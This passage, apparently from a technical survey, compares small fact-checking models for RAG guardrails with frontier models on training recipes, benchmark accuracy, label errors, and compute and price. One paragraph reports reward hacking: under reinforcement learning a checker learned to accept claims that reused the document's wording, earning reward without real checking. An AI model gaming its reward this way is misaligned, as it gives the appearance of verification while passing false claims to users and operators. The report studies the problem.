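HalluGuard and ThinknCheck are also trained on written reasons supplied by a larger model. Bergeron and colleagues started with 250,000 English documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and kept 86,024 after filtering out unsafe, low-quality and repetitive ones. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each document in one of 18 styles and then wrote one claim for it. Half the claims were supported by the document, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter went beyond it.

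Next, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B judged every claim and explained their verdicts. The researchers paired the two answers to each claim, treating the larger model's as good and the smaller model's as bad. They dropped a pair if the good answer disagreed with the intended label, or if either of two other language models did not prefer it. They used the remaining 75,360 pairs to train a 4-billion-parameter model by preference tuning, which makes the good answer more likely, both on its own and relative to the bad one.

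The following comparisons use an earlier version of HalluGuard, which scored 75.7 percent on LLM-AggreFact, up from 73.8 percent for the same model before training. With supervised training on the good answers alone, the score fell to 48.1 percent. Such a large drop is odd because the good answers came from a better model, but formatting may explain part of it, since the scoring counted any answer in the wrong format as an error. The check by two extra models added only 0.4 points.

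Rao and colleagues got the opposite result with ThinknCheck. They had GPT-4o-mini write its reasoning and a verdict for each of 30,400 human-labelled examples from LLM-AggreFact's development set, then kept the 24,100 where its verdict matched the human label. Supervised training on these examples produced the score of 78.1 percent.

They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Answers earned points for the right format and the right verdict. This lowered the untrained model's score from 55.7 to 52.6 percent. Starting from a supervised model, it gave 74.2 percent. The model had learned to accept claims that reused the document's wording, since this often earned the reward without any real checking. The run lasted only 400 steps with one simple reward, so it's weak evidence against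 reinforcement learning in general.

HalluGuard's training pairs contain complete good and bad explanations, while ThinknCheck's reward is only a number and doesn't assess the reasoning. EAVer uses preference tuning more narrowly than HalluGuard, as an optional last step. Its pairs come from cases where the model found enough evidence but gave the wrong verdict, and the two answers in each pair differ only in the verdict. A shop could sensibly start with supervised training on good explanations and use preference tuning only for the errors that remain.

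### What a checker inherits from its teacher

When a larger model writes or labels the training data, the checker can learn that model's mistakes. *It's All Training* (2026) notes the same danger for language models in general, which can pick up another model's hallucinations from the synthetic text it wrote.

*MiniCheck* includes a human check that indicates roughly how common such mistakes are. Three researchers labelled 40 examples from each set and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched their final answers for 80 percent of the claim-to-document examples and 78 percent of the document-to-claim examples. The researchers' initial individual labels matched the final answers 85 and 88 percent of the time, so some cases were debatable. With only 40 examples per set, each figure could be off by about 12 points.

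The label on one example in the paper also looks doubtful. It marks a passage about the Hollywood strikes as supporting the claim that production delays had dashed box-office hopes for 2024. The passage gives a matching estimate of the losses, but the remark about dashed hopes comes in the next passage.

Random labeling mistakes do less damage than consistent ones. If a teacher model mislabels one in five examples at random, correct labels are still four times as common as wrong ones, and the checker can learn the right rule. But if the teacher always labels examples as if clearance goods were not sale goods, the checker will probably learn to make the same mistake. A test set labeled by the same teacher would not reveal it.

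The table compares several checkers with the larger models that wrote or labelled their data. The scores are balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, which had ten datasets instead of eleven when *MiniCheck* used it.

| Checker | Score | Teacher | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | GPT-4 | 75.3% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa version, threshold of 0.5 | 75.6% | GPT-4o | 75.9% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa version, tuned thresholds | 77.2% | GPT-4o | 75.9% |
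| HalluGuard, earlier version | 75.7% | Llama-3.3-70B for claims | 74.5% |
| HalluGuard, earlier version | 75.7% | Qwen3-32B for good answers | 77.6% |
| ThinknCheck | 78.1% | GPT-4o-mini | 74.0% |

A checker can apparently match and sometimes beat its teacher, partly because the teacher often has an easier task. For example, a teacher such as GPT-4o doesn't have to judge whether a document supports a claim if it has just removed the relation that the claim depends on, although the label will be wrong if the same information is still elsewhere in the document.

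None of these results clearly shows that a small model became a better judge by learning only from a larger one. FactCG's lead over GPT-4o depends on tuned thresholds, which GPT-4o didn't have. ThinknCheck has the largest lead, but it learned from human labels in the same datasets it was tested on. Its training data also excluded the examples where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with those labels, which made up about a fifth of the data and probably included many of the hardest cases.

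### Adapting to banking documents

In *RAGulator*, Poey, Liu and Zhong (2025) built checkers for OCBC, a bank whose staff use RAG systems to read sustainability documents and credit policies. They trained the checkers on 73,904 examples from public collections of news, medical papers and sentence pairs, without using any bank documents. Many of the unsupported examples paired a summary with an unrelated article, which is much cheaper than having a large model write subtle errors.

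To prepare the data, the researchers used Llama-3.1-70B to mark which sentences in an article supported each summary sentence. They could then cut the articles into pieces short enough for their small models. On a sample of 2,696 article sentences, Llama's marks agreed with human ones 98.5 percent of the time.

The researchers then labelled 570 answers from the bank's own systems by hand. The table shows how often each checker ranks a random unsupported answer as more suspicious than a random supported one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

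| Checker | Sustainability (386 answers) | Credit policy (184 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 81.7% | 75.7% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa version | 84.8% | 84.2% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| RAGulator, DeBERTa version | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| RAGulator, random forest | 89.7% | 89.6% |

The DeBERTa version ranked answers better than Llama, the much larger model that had labelled some of its training data. With tuned thresholds, however, Llama had a slightly higher F1 score on the sustainability answers, at 78.9 percent compared with 77.6. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the best model the bank could have downloaded, performed almost the same as the DeBERTa version on both sets when used unchanged, but it is much larger.

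The random forest, which combines many simple decision rules, did surprisingly well given that it uses only five measures of how closely an answer's words and meaning resemble the documents. Its success suggests that many unsupported answers at the bank differed obviously from their sources. The same measures would probably miss an answer that gives a refund period of 30 days when the policy allows 14. Poey and colleagues acknowledge that their random substitutions may be less realistic than errors written by a large model, and advise choosing a checker by how well it performs in its intended use.

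A small number of specialised examples can also help. Rao and colleagues added 614 scientific claims and 398 arithmetic ones to ThinknCheck's training data. Its accuracy on arithmetic claims rose from 52.2 to 61.0 percent, and its score on scientific claims rose from 64.7 to 66.4. Its LLM-AggreFact score also rose, from 78.1 to 79.2, so the extra training didn't weaken its general ability. However, 61 percent is still poor when guessing gives 50, and the new examples came from the same sources as the specialised tests.

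### Other languages

The MiniCheck and HalluGuard training data is all in English. Flan-T5, the base of MiniCheck-FT5, was also trained on text in other languages, but *MiniCheck* doesn't test the checker in those languages because the researchers found no suitable human-labelled data.

*When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues) provides some evidence from a related task. It compares small and large models on X-Fact, a set of 31,189 claims in 25 languages from fact-checking websites. Each claim has up to five pieces of evidence and one of seven ratings, which range from true through partly true to false, plus labels for complicated cases. The researchers trained two small models fully. They prompted three larger models with examples, and also trained them with LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources and leaves most of a model's parameters unchanged. The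 table gives macro-F1 for the small models and the best result for any large model on each test.

| Model | Familiar languages and sources | New sources | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, 0.27 billion parameters | 57.7% | 47.6% | 43.2% |
| mT5, 0.58 billion parameters | 47.6% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Best of three models with 7 to 12 billion | 16.9% | 16.1% | 15.4% |

XLM-R's large lead doesn't show that small models are better at fact-checking in other languages. The larger models had barely learned the task, since guessing at random among seven labels would give a macro-F1 of at most 14 percent. Shcharbakova and colleagues list the difference in training methods as a limitation and say there may still be problems reading the models' outputs. But XLM-R scored 51.4 percent even when they trained only its final layer.

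The labels also rate whether a claim is true, not whether the evidence supports it. The best large-model result on familiar material came from a model that was given no evidence. For a guardrail, XLM-R's drop of about 10 points on new sources and 14.5 on new languages is more useful to know. If a shop starts selling in Poland, its English checker may not work there, even if the base model was trained on plenty of Polish text.

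### When to train, adapt or use a checker unchanged

An existing checker is the best starting point for claims in English that each depend on one short passage. OCBC's results show that a general model can do well on specialised documents it has never seen. If the checker makes mistakes, the operator should first find out whether the reference caused them, because training won't fix an outdated policy or a search that returns the wrong page.

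Adapting a checker makes sense when it has the right evidence but keeps making the same kind of mistake, such as failing to treat clearance goods as sale goods. The shop could use its own policies to write pairs of examples that differ in one important detail. Both examples might have the same claim, but only one document would include the sentence saying that clearance goods count as sale items. A few hundred such pairs, mixed with general examples, would be a reasonable first attempt, given the gains from ThinknCheck's thousand extra examples. A person should check a sample of the labels, and the shop should keep some of its real answers out of training for a final test.

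Training a new checker takes more work and is mainly worthwhile when no existing one fits. For example, the operator may need support for another language, a model small enough for its own hardware, a licence that permits commercial use, or an output such as the type of error. The operator can still start from a pretrained model and an existing dataset, as every recipe here does.

In either case, training should teach the checker to compare a claim with a policy, and the policy itself should stay in the reference. If the correct refund period is 30 days in every example, the checker may learn to approve that number without reading the document. Varying the period across examples makes the checker look it up, so the shop can change its policy without retraining the model.

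## Comparing small checkers with larger models for accuracy

The best small checkers now come close to frontier models in accuracy on average, as we would expect if checking a claim against a text is easier than answering a question. But they tend to make different mistakes from larger models, which still do better on some kinds of claims.

### What LLM-AggreFact contains

LLM-AggreFact combines eleven datasets in which expert annotators marked whether a document supports a claim. The test split has 29,320 claims, mostly from text that language models wrote. The last column of the table gives the range of balanced accuracy among the six models with the highest averages. Hobbs and Hinson took these figures from the leaderboard in November 2026.

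| Dataset | Source of the claims | Supported | Unsupported | Six best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | RAG answers, summaries and text written from data | 15,102 | 1,269 | 87.0–90.5% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 2,971 | 731 | 59.0–60.6% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,121 | 790 | 82.7–89.2% |
| REVEAL | Steps in chains of reasoning | 400 | 1,310 | 88.6–91.6% |
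| FactCheck-GPT | Answers collected for testing fact-checkers | 376 | 1,190 | 77.0–80.8% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 789 | 299 | 71.4–78.6% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of meetings | 622 | 150 | 79.7–83.7% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of media interviews | 554 | 172 | 72.4–75.3% |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 501 | 57 | 63.9–67.8% |
| AggreFact-XSum | News summaries of one sentence | 285 | 273 | 75.5–78.6% |
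| WiCE | Wikipedia text and the sources it cites | 111 | 247 | 82.7–87.1% |

The score depends far more on the dataset than on which of these models is used. All six score about 90 percent on REVEAL and about 60 percent on ExpertQA, so a checker's average score is a poor predictor of how it would perform on a shop's refund replies.

Small datasets also have a large influence on the average. RAGTruth contains 56 percent of the claims but makes up only one-eleventh of the average. One extra mistake on an unsupported claim in AggreFact-CNN lowers a model's average by 0.08 points, about 22 times as much as the same mistake in RAGTruth.

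### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Model | Date of score | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 2024 | 0.8 billion | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | Undisclosed | 75.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | Undisclosed | 77.2% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 2024 | 7.7 billion | 77.4% |
| ThinknCheck | April 2026 | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| Nimble-v4 | November 2026 | 9 billion | 77.8% |
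| Jev 1.13 | November 2026 | Undisclosed | 78.7% |
| Clef | November 2026 | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| Nimble-v4-max | November 2026 | 27 billion | 79.5% |

By the end of 2024, a small checker had already caught up with the large models of the time. Progress since then has been slow. Nimble-v4 is slightly larger than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and scores only 0.4 points higher two years later, and the models that score near 79 percent and have published sizes are about three times as large. The scores for GPT-4 and MiniCheck-FT5 cover only ten datasets, so they are only roughly comparable with the later models' scores.

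The leaderboard is meant for zero-shot results, from models that haven't seen examples from these datasets. Rao and colleagues' ThinknCheck trained on such examples, which gives it an advantage.

Hobbs and Hinson's own system had the highest score as of 15 November 2026, at 79.51 percent, just above Nimble-v4-max at 79.45 percent. But it isn't a small checker, because it combines two decision models with a frontier model, which it needed for about four claims in five.

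Zero-shot testing probably understates how well large models can check facts. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 12 general language models with and without nine worked examples in the prompt. The examples improved every model but one, and OpenAI's o1 with examples did best overall. An operator using a frontier model as a checker would presumably include such examples, so a fair comparison would favor small checkers a little less than the leaderboard does.

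### The same 495 claims for Jev and GPT-6 Astra

Two models with the same average may fail on different claims. To examine this, do Rosario and Atef gave Jev and GPT-6 Astra the same 45 claims from the development split of each of the eleven datasets. They told both models to use only the document and to reject a claim if any important part was missing, wrong or exaggerated. Jev passed 46 unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra passed 28.

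The researchers found one unfair difference before publication. Jev's instructions listed wrong names as a reason to reject a claim, while Astra's didn't. They corrected this and ran Astra again. These are the results from the corrected runs:

| Measure | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | 73.27% | 73.83% |
| Plain accuracy | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Claims judged supported | 58.4% | 49.7% |
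| Passed claims that were supported | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| False-verification rate | 23.2% | 14.1% |

Astra leads in balanced accuracy by only 0.56 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from a 5.6-point lead for Astra to a 4.5-point lead for Jev. The comparison therefore found no clear difference between the models, but it doesn't show that they are equally good. Jev leads on plain accuracy because 60 percent of the claims are supported and Jev judges more claims supported than Astra does.

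The models disagreed on 15.2 percent of the claims. Jev was right on 41 of these and Astra on 34. Both were wrong on another 66 claims, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Astra was wrong on about two-thirds of the claims that Jev got wrong, so a second opinion from a frontier model would not correct most of Jev's errors.

The models differ most clearly on the unsupported claims. Both passed 24 of the 198, Jev alone passed another 22, and Astra alone passed four. Jev's false-verification rate is 9.1 points higher, with an interval from 4.6 to 13.6, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

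Results for single datasets are much less reliable. Jev did better on six datasets and Astra on five. On ExpertQA, Jev scored 60.5 percent and Astra 46.1, while on AggreFact-CNN Jev scored 48.7 and Astra 68.8. The RAGTruth sample had only four unsupported claims, and both models caught all of them.

Astra also had little chance to reason in the experiment, because it ran at low effort and was told not to write out any reasoning. It used no internal reasoning on 407 claims. At high effort, with the same instruction, its balanced accuracy rose to 74.11 percent and its false-verification rate fell to 13.1 percent. A prompt that encouraged reasoning might have helped more.

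There are two other reasons to treat the near-tie cautiously. First, an earlier run of Jev on the same claims scored 0.8 points lower, a larger difference than the gap between Jev and Astra. Second, Do Rosario and Atef work for a company that sells claim verification and has an interest in cheap checking, though they released all their predictions. Jev also scored more than five points lower here than on the leaderboard, which used different claims, so neither model's score in this experiment can be ranked against the leaderboard.

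### How equal scores hide different errors

Hobbs and Hinson found a similar pattern when they tested the three models in their system separately. They don't name the models, but two are commercial decision models and the third is a general-purpose frontier model. The comparison used 2,992 test claims, 272 from each dataset, split as evenly as possible between supported and unsupported claims.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides a third comparison. The researchers asked each model whether each of 2,675 complete responses from RAGTruth contained anything that conflicted with its source or lacked support. The general-purpose model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

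| Test | Model | Supported kept | Unsupported caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and Hinson, single claims | Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| | Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| | Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, whole responses | Decider | 96.8% | 68.5% | 82.7% |
| | Jev | 85.6% | 79.4% | 82.5% |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 71.2% | 94.1% | 82.7% |

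Decider's rate of keeping sound responses is about 26 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Sol's, but its rate of catching faulty ones is about 26 points lower, so the two have the same balanced accuracy.

Suppose the shop's assistant writes 1,000 replies, 100 of them with an error. At these rates, Decider would let through about 32 faulty replies and block 29 sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol would let through only 6 faulty replies but block 259 sound ones. Decider suits a shop where a wrong answer is a minor nuisance, and GPT-6 Sol suits one where each false promise is expensive and staff have time to review the blocked replies.

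The cheaper models were more permissive in all three comparisons. The thresholds may explain part of this. An operator could make Decider stricter by raising its threshold, but couldn't do the same with Astra because its interface doesn't provide a probability.

Cheap models can also be too strict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra on 3,000 short answers from HaluEval, a dataset that pairs each question with a correct and a hallucinated answer and provides evidence for judging them. Jev caught 80.1 percent of the hallucinated answers and Astra 79.6 percent, but Jev was slightly less accurate overall because it rejected more of the correct ones. An operator therefore can't tell which way a model will err without testing it on text similar to what it will check.

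Rankings can also change depending on whether models check single claims or whole responses. Clef scores 87.3 percent on RAGTruth's individual claims on the leaderboard, but only 68.2 percent on the complete RAGTruth responses in Liu and colleagues' test. The two tests also used different prompts, so text length may not explain the whole drop. Even so, scores on single claims are a poor basis for choosing a model to check whole responses.

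### Claims that favour larger models

Small checkers struggle most consistently with verdicts that they have to work out. Li and colleagues grouped their test items by the skill required and compared Jev with Astra. Jev was within about two points of Astra when a judge could read the verdict directly from the text, as with factual support in HaluEval, but it trailed by 7.0 points on expert knowledge, 12.9 on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles.

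Both models were right on at least 99 percent of the code pairs in which a bug was visible in the text. Jev was 21.4 points behind the other model on problems from LiveCodeBench, where a judge has to trace what the program does.

Most of these items ask which of two answers is better, with no reference to check them against, so they overstate the problem for a fact-checking guardrail. But small models also did worse on tests closer to fact-checking. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck-7B, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model, was well behind o1 on Hover and CoverBench, two datasets that require several steps of reasoning from the document. When Liu and colleagues tested whether models could find contradictions within a text, Jev missed 49 percent of those in documents and 81 percent of those in step-by-step reasoning. Balanced accuracy over both sets was 77.1 percent for GPT-6 Sol,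 73.3 percent for Decider and 69.0 percent for Jev. The shop's Gold membership claim is of this harder type because it depends on two pages.

The low SciFact scores of MiniCheck-7B and ThinknCheck suggest that scientific claims are also difficult, but Rao and colleagues don't report a frontier model's score on that dataset. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares an entailment model with three larger open models on scientific claims. When the entailment model and a larger model disagreed, the larger one was right 76 to 78 percent of the time and the entailment model 12 to 14 percent. In most disagreements, the larger model answered that there wasn't enough evidence, while the entailment model chose "support" or "contradict".

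The larger models were sometimes too cautious, and the entailment model correctly judged between 153 and 190 of the claims that each larger model got wrong. But an entailment model that often gives a definite verdict on thin evidence is a poor guardrail for scientific text.

Long inputs are another weakness, although the evidence is indirect. Subramanian gave models 243 pairs of responses with contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens and asked which response was better. Jev and Decider both chose correctly 70.8 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 scored 81.3 percent without reasoning and 82.7 percent with it, a lead of 10 to 12 points. The much smaller Kev-4B scored 78.0 percent at 4,000 tokens but about 20 points lower at 8,000.

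Model size doesn't fully explain these results, because Claude Opus 5.5, another frontier model, scored only 71.8 percent. Choosing between two responses is also a different task from checking one claim. On LLM-AggreFact, Hobbs and Hinson's two decision models scored about 80 percent with documents under 200 words and about 74 to 75 percent with documents of 800 words or more. This suggests that length affects claim-checking too, though the longer documents come from a different mix of datasets. A checker may therefore be less accurate when given a complete set of terms and conditions than when given a one-line refund policy.

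ExpertQA is different because larger models don't do better on it. The six leading models score between 59.0 and 60.6 percent, and the frontier model in Hobbs and Hinson's sample scored 60.3. If size were the main obstacle, the frontier model should have scored higher. Either these claims are very hard for every current model, or the labels are unreliable.

### Where reading is easier than answering

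These results support using small checkers when the reference states the answer and the checker only has to recognise it, as with the claim "Refunds are available within 30 days". When the reference gives only the premises, the checker has to derive the answer before comparing it with the claim, so a larger model's ability to reason becomes useful.

Li and colleagues' results by difficulty fit this explanation. They rated each item's difficulty by how many of 13 other language models got it wrong. On the 3,286 items that all 13 got right, Jev scored 99.8 percent and Astra 99.7 percent. Jev trailed Astra by 13.1 points on items that three to five models got wrong, and by 15.3 points on items that six to nine got wrong. Both scored 9.6 percent on the hardest items. A larger model therefore helps mainly with moderately difficult cases.

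Having a reference can also matter more than model size. Li and colleagues tested Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 on summaries with the source document available, and each model agreed with the human labels 69 to 70 percent of the time. On general responses without a reference, agreement fell to between 53.5 and 56.0 percent, not much better than guessing. GPT-5.4 without a reference did worse than GPT-4.1 mini with one. The two sets contain different kinds of text, so the missing reference may not explain the entire drop.

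Most of the evidence for small checkers comes from Jev, whose size is unknown, and from decision models with 27 billion parameters. There is less evidence about models with under 1 billion parameters, which would be much easier for a shop to run itself. FactCG's score with tuned thresholds suggests that models of that size may lose only a few points of average accuracy.

### How much of the ceiling lies in the labels

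Labeling errors might also explain the near-ties. If many labels are wrong, a better model loses points for correct verdicts, and models of different ability end up with similar scores.

Seo and colleagues looked for such labels in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. They had already used a language model to remove statements that were unclear without their surrounding text. The search then worked as follows:

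1. Four large language models judged every example, and the researchers kept those where at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Other language models assessed the reasoning behind each dissenting verdict. An example stayed in only if the reasoning was complete, coherent and faithful, which left 344 examples.
3. Two human annotators reviewed each of these examples and decided whether the label was wrong, the model was wrong, or the case was open to debate.

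They found 117 wrong labels (6.7 percent of all the examples) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1 percent). In one ambiguous case, a news summary mentions the "Red Devils" and the article mentions only "United". A reader who knows that both names refer to Manchester United would call the summary supported, but the article alone doesn't establish the connection. Other cases involved rounding, such as a document that gives a figure as 1,000.3 and a claim that gives it as 1,000.

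The researchers then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and scored the models again. The table gives macro-F1 scores for some of the models, all tested without worked examples.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| o1 | 72.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with reasoning training | 70.8% | 82.9% |
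| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 67.2% |

Under the revised labels, MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth among nine models, going from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind. The original labels had made this small checker look better relative to frontier models than it was.

However, the method somewhat exaggerates this shift. It could only correct a label that at least one of four large models had rejected, so it couldn't find wrong labels that all four accepted. The researchers left those four models out of the ranking, but other large models probably give similar verdicts and would gain from the same corrections. MiniCheck-7B would gain less if its mistakes differed from theirs.

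These figures imply a rough ceiling for measured accuracy. A perfect checker would lose 6.7 points to wrong labels. If it matched the human label on half of the ambiguous examples, it would lose about 4.5 more and score about 89 percent. If LLM-AggreFact has similar error rates, wrong and debatable labels could explain about half of the gap between today's best scores and 100 percent, and model mistakes would explain the rest.

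Some datasets have many more label errors than others. In the AggreFact-CNN sample, unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21 after the review, while supported ones rose from 47 to 62. In ExpertQA, unsupported examples fell from 50 to 29. The leading models score lowest on these two datasets. The search concentrated on cases where models disagreed with the labels, so it inevitably examined more examples from datasets with low scores, but human annotators confirmed the corrections. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims in the test split, so a few wrong labels among them could change the order of the leading models.

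Li and colleagues found that bad labels can change which model appears more accurate. On 240 HaluEval answers, Jev had 30 errors and Astra had 32 under the original labels. One member of the team reviewed the disputed answers without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. After the labels were corrected, Jev had 10 errors and Astra had four. The original labels had counted both models wrong on 26 of the reviewed answers, but the evidence didn't support 24 of those labels.

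Some of the 66 claims that both models missed in Do Rosario and Atef's experiment may have similar problems. Nobody has published a review of those claims, so it's unclear whether corrected labels would favour Astra there too. Part of the apparent tie could be due to noise in the labels.

FaithJudge, the method behind Tamber and colleagues' second hallucination leaderboard, also relies on examples labeled by humans. Like the worked examples in Seo and colleagues' prompts, these can show a model how annotators treat borderline cases, but the model may repeat any mistakes in the annotations.

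### Public test answers and one-point gaps

The LLM-AggreFact test labels are public, and Hobbs and Hinson say they can't rule out that a model saw them in training. The same applies to every system on the leaderboard. A model could have accidentally learned the answers from web text, and its score would then overstate how well it handles new claims.

Their system scored 80.07 percent on the development claims they had used to set its rules, 79.26 percent on fresh development claims and 79.51 percent on the test split. Tuning the system to the benchmark's style, which is a milder problem than exposure to the test labels, therefore seems to have added less than a point. The scores don't show whether any of the three underlying models had seen those labels.

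Most gaps at the top of the leaderboard are too small to matter. The five best published models are all within one point of each other. The leaderboard doesn't give intervals, but Hobbs and Hinson calculate a 95 percent interval of 78.47 to 80.53 for their score. During the test run, their system's average rose from 79.03 percent after 4,739 claims to 79.89 at a later checkpoint, then fell to 79.51 by the end, though the system hadn't changed.

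A comparison on the same claims can detect smaller differences, because both models are tested on the same easy and hard cases. In such a comparison, Hobbs and Hinson's system beat one of its decision models by 1.66 points, with an interval from 0.80 to 2.53. Leaderboard averages alone don't allow this calculation. Clef's 0.3-point lead over Jev is therefore a poor reason to choose Clef, especially when the two may differ by many more points in how often they pass a false claim.

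## Working out the time and cost of checking

Small checkers come close to frontier models in average accuracy, so operators often choose between them on time and cost. The amount of computing, the price and the user's wait are separate, and a checker can do well on one and badly on another. Ten checks need ten times as much computing as one, but the user may wait hardly any longer if the checks run in parallel. The price of a hosted model also depends on what its maker decides to charge.

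### Why a checker is faster

A checker has fewer parameters than the generating model, so it needs less computation per token. It also processes the policy and the claim together in a single forward pass, while the generating model needs another pass for every token it generates. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes, one after another.

A model uses all its parameters to write each token, and the hardware has to fetch them from memory every time. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, that means fetching 140 gigabytes per token. When the model reads 1,000 tokens together, the hardware can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them. Reading a long document can therefore take less time than writing a short reply. A checker that writes out its reasoning loses much of this advantage.

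### Counting the operations

A common estimate is that a model performs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300, which takes 2 × 70 billion × 1,300 operations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁴. MiniCheck-FT5, which has 0.77 billion parameters, then tests ten claims against a 1,000-token document. This takes 2 × 0.77 billion × 10,000 operations, or about 1.5 × 10¹³, so checking adds about 8 percent to the computation.

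The estimate leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which matters more as texts get longer. *REFRAG* (2025) notes that the time a model takes to produce its first token grows with the square of the prompt's length.

It also assumes that a model uses each parameter once per token, but SummaC's base model, ALBERT, reuses the same parameters in every layer. In *MiniCheck*'s cost comparison, the simpler version of SummaC had only 60 million parameters but cost more than three times as much to run as MiniCheck-FT5.

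### When the advantage disappears

A small checker can use more computation than the model that generated the text if it runs often enough. *MiniCheck* reports that the biographies in FActScore, which are 110 to 150 words long, contain 26 to 41 facts each. Comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. At 1,000 tokens per check, 150 checks with MiniCheck-FT5 need about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, more than a 70-billion-parameter model needs to generate a 300-token answer.

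Even that comparison favors the checker. A model writing a 150-word biography from memory has no documents to read and generates about 200 tokens. This would take about 2.8 × 10¹³ operations, roughly an eighth of what the checks need.

Larger checkers lose the advantage much sooner. The table uses the same 1,000-token checks and the same 300-token answer.

| Size of checker | Operations for ten checks | Checks that equal the generating model's work |
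|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion (FactCG) | 8.0 × 10¹² | 228 |
| 0.77 billion (MiniCheck-FT5) | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 118 |
| 7.7 billion (Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B) | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 12 |
| 27 billion (Clef) | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3 |

A 27-billion-parameter decision model that checks ten claims separately does about three times as much computing as the model that wrote the answer. It can still finish sooner, because it doesn't have to work token by token.

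### Measured delays

Published timings come from different hardware and tasks, so they give a rough range and can't be used to rank the checkers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) marks its timing of MiniCheck as not comparable with its other results because MiniCheck ran on an older graphics card.

The figure for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B comes from its maker, Bespoke Labs, which doesn't state the length of the document. Li and colleagues timed hosted models on 120 judgments, a third of them about factual support, and included network time. Poey and colleagues measured their checkers' speed in sentences per second. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) gives a similar figure for complete answers from RAGTruth, where the source, question and answer together average 801 tokens.

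| Model | Hardware | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | One modern GPU | About 200 ms; under 100 ms with optional optimisations |
| Jev | Hosted | Median 150 ms; 95 percent within 240 ms |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | Hosted | Median 1,890 ms; 95 percent within 3,860 ms |
| RAGulator, DeBERTa version | One V100 GPU | 19 sentences per second |
| RAGulator, XLM-RoBERTa version | One V100 GPU | 26 sentences per second |
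| Llama-3.1-70B | Four H100 GPUs | 3 sentences per second |
| LettuceDetect | One GPU | 30 to 60 answers per second |

A model's size only loosely predicts its speed. Li and colleagues also ran open decision models with 26 to 31 billion parameters on a single H100, and most had median times between 42 and 245 milliseconds. But two models built on the same 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma took 62 and 903 milliseconds, so how a developer sets up a model can affect its speed far more than size does.

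Preparing the input can also take longer than classifying it. RAGulator's random forest is a tiny model, but it processed only two sentences per second, fewer than Llama did on much more powerful hardware, because two other models must first compare the answer with every sentence in the document. Poey and colleagues suggest reusing results that the RAG system already computed during its search.

### What checking costs

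In 2024, *MiniCheck* reported that checking 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4. The lower figure is for one GPU at $0.80 an hour, so the run took about 18 minutes, or 12 claims per second. T5-NLI-Mixed, a specialised checker with 11 billion parameters, needed two GPUs and cost $7.39, more than the $4.75 for GPT-3.5. Rewriting the claims to make sense on their own raised the GPT-4 total from $107 to $161, and splitting them into atomic facts raised it to $212.

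The gap was still large in October 2026, when Do Rosario and Atef reported costs of $0.048 per thousand claims for Jev and $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures come from their 495-claim comparison and use list prices from September. Astra cost 187 times as much, which breaks down as follows:

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $0.042 | $10 | × 238 |
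| Input tokens per claim | 1,139 | 843 | ÷ 1.35 |
| Output charge per thousand claims | None | $0.50 | × 1.06 |

Nearly all of the difference in cost comes from the price of input. Request length doesn't explain it, since Jev's requests were longer than Astra's. Jev's free output also made little difference, because Astra's replies averaged only ten tokens. If TypeSafe charged for Jev's output at its input rate, the ratio would still be 181. The ratio compares two companies' prices, so it doesn't mean that Astra does 187 times as much computing, and it will change when either company changes its prices.

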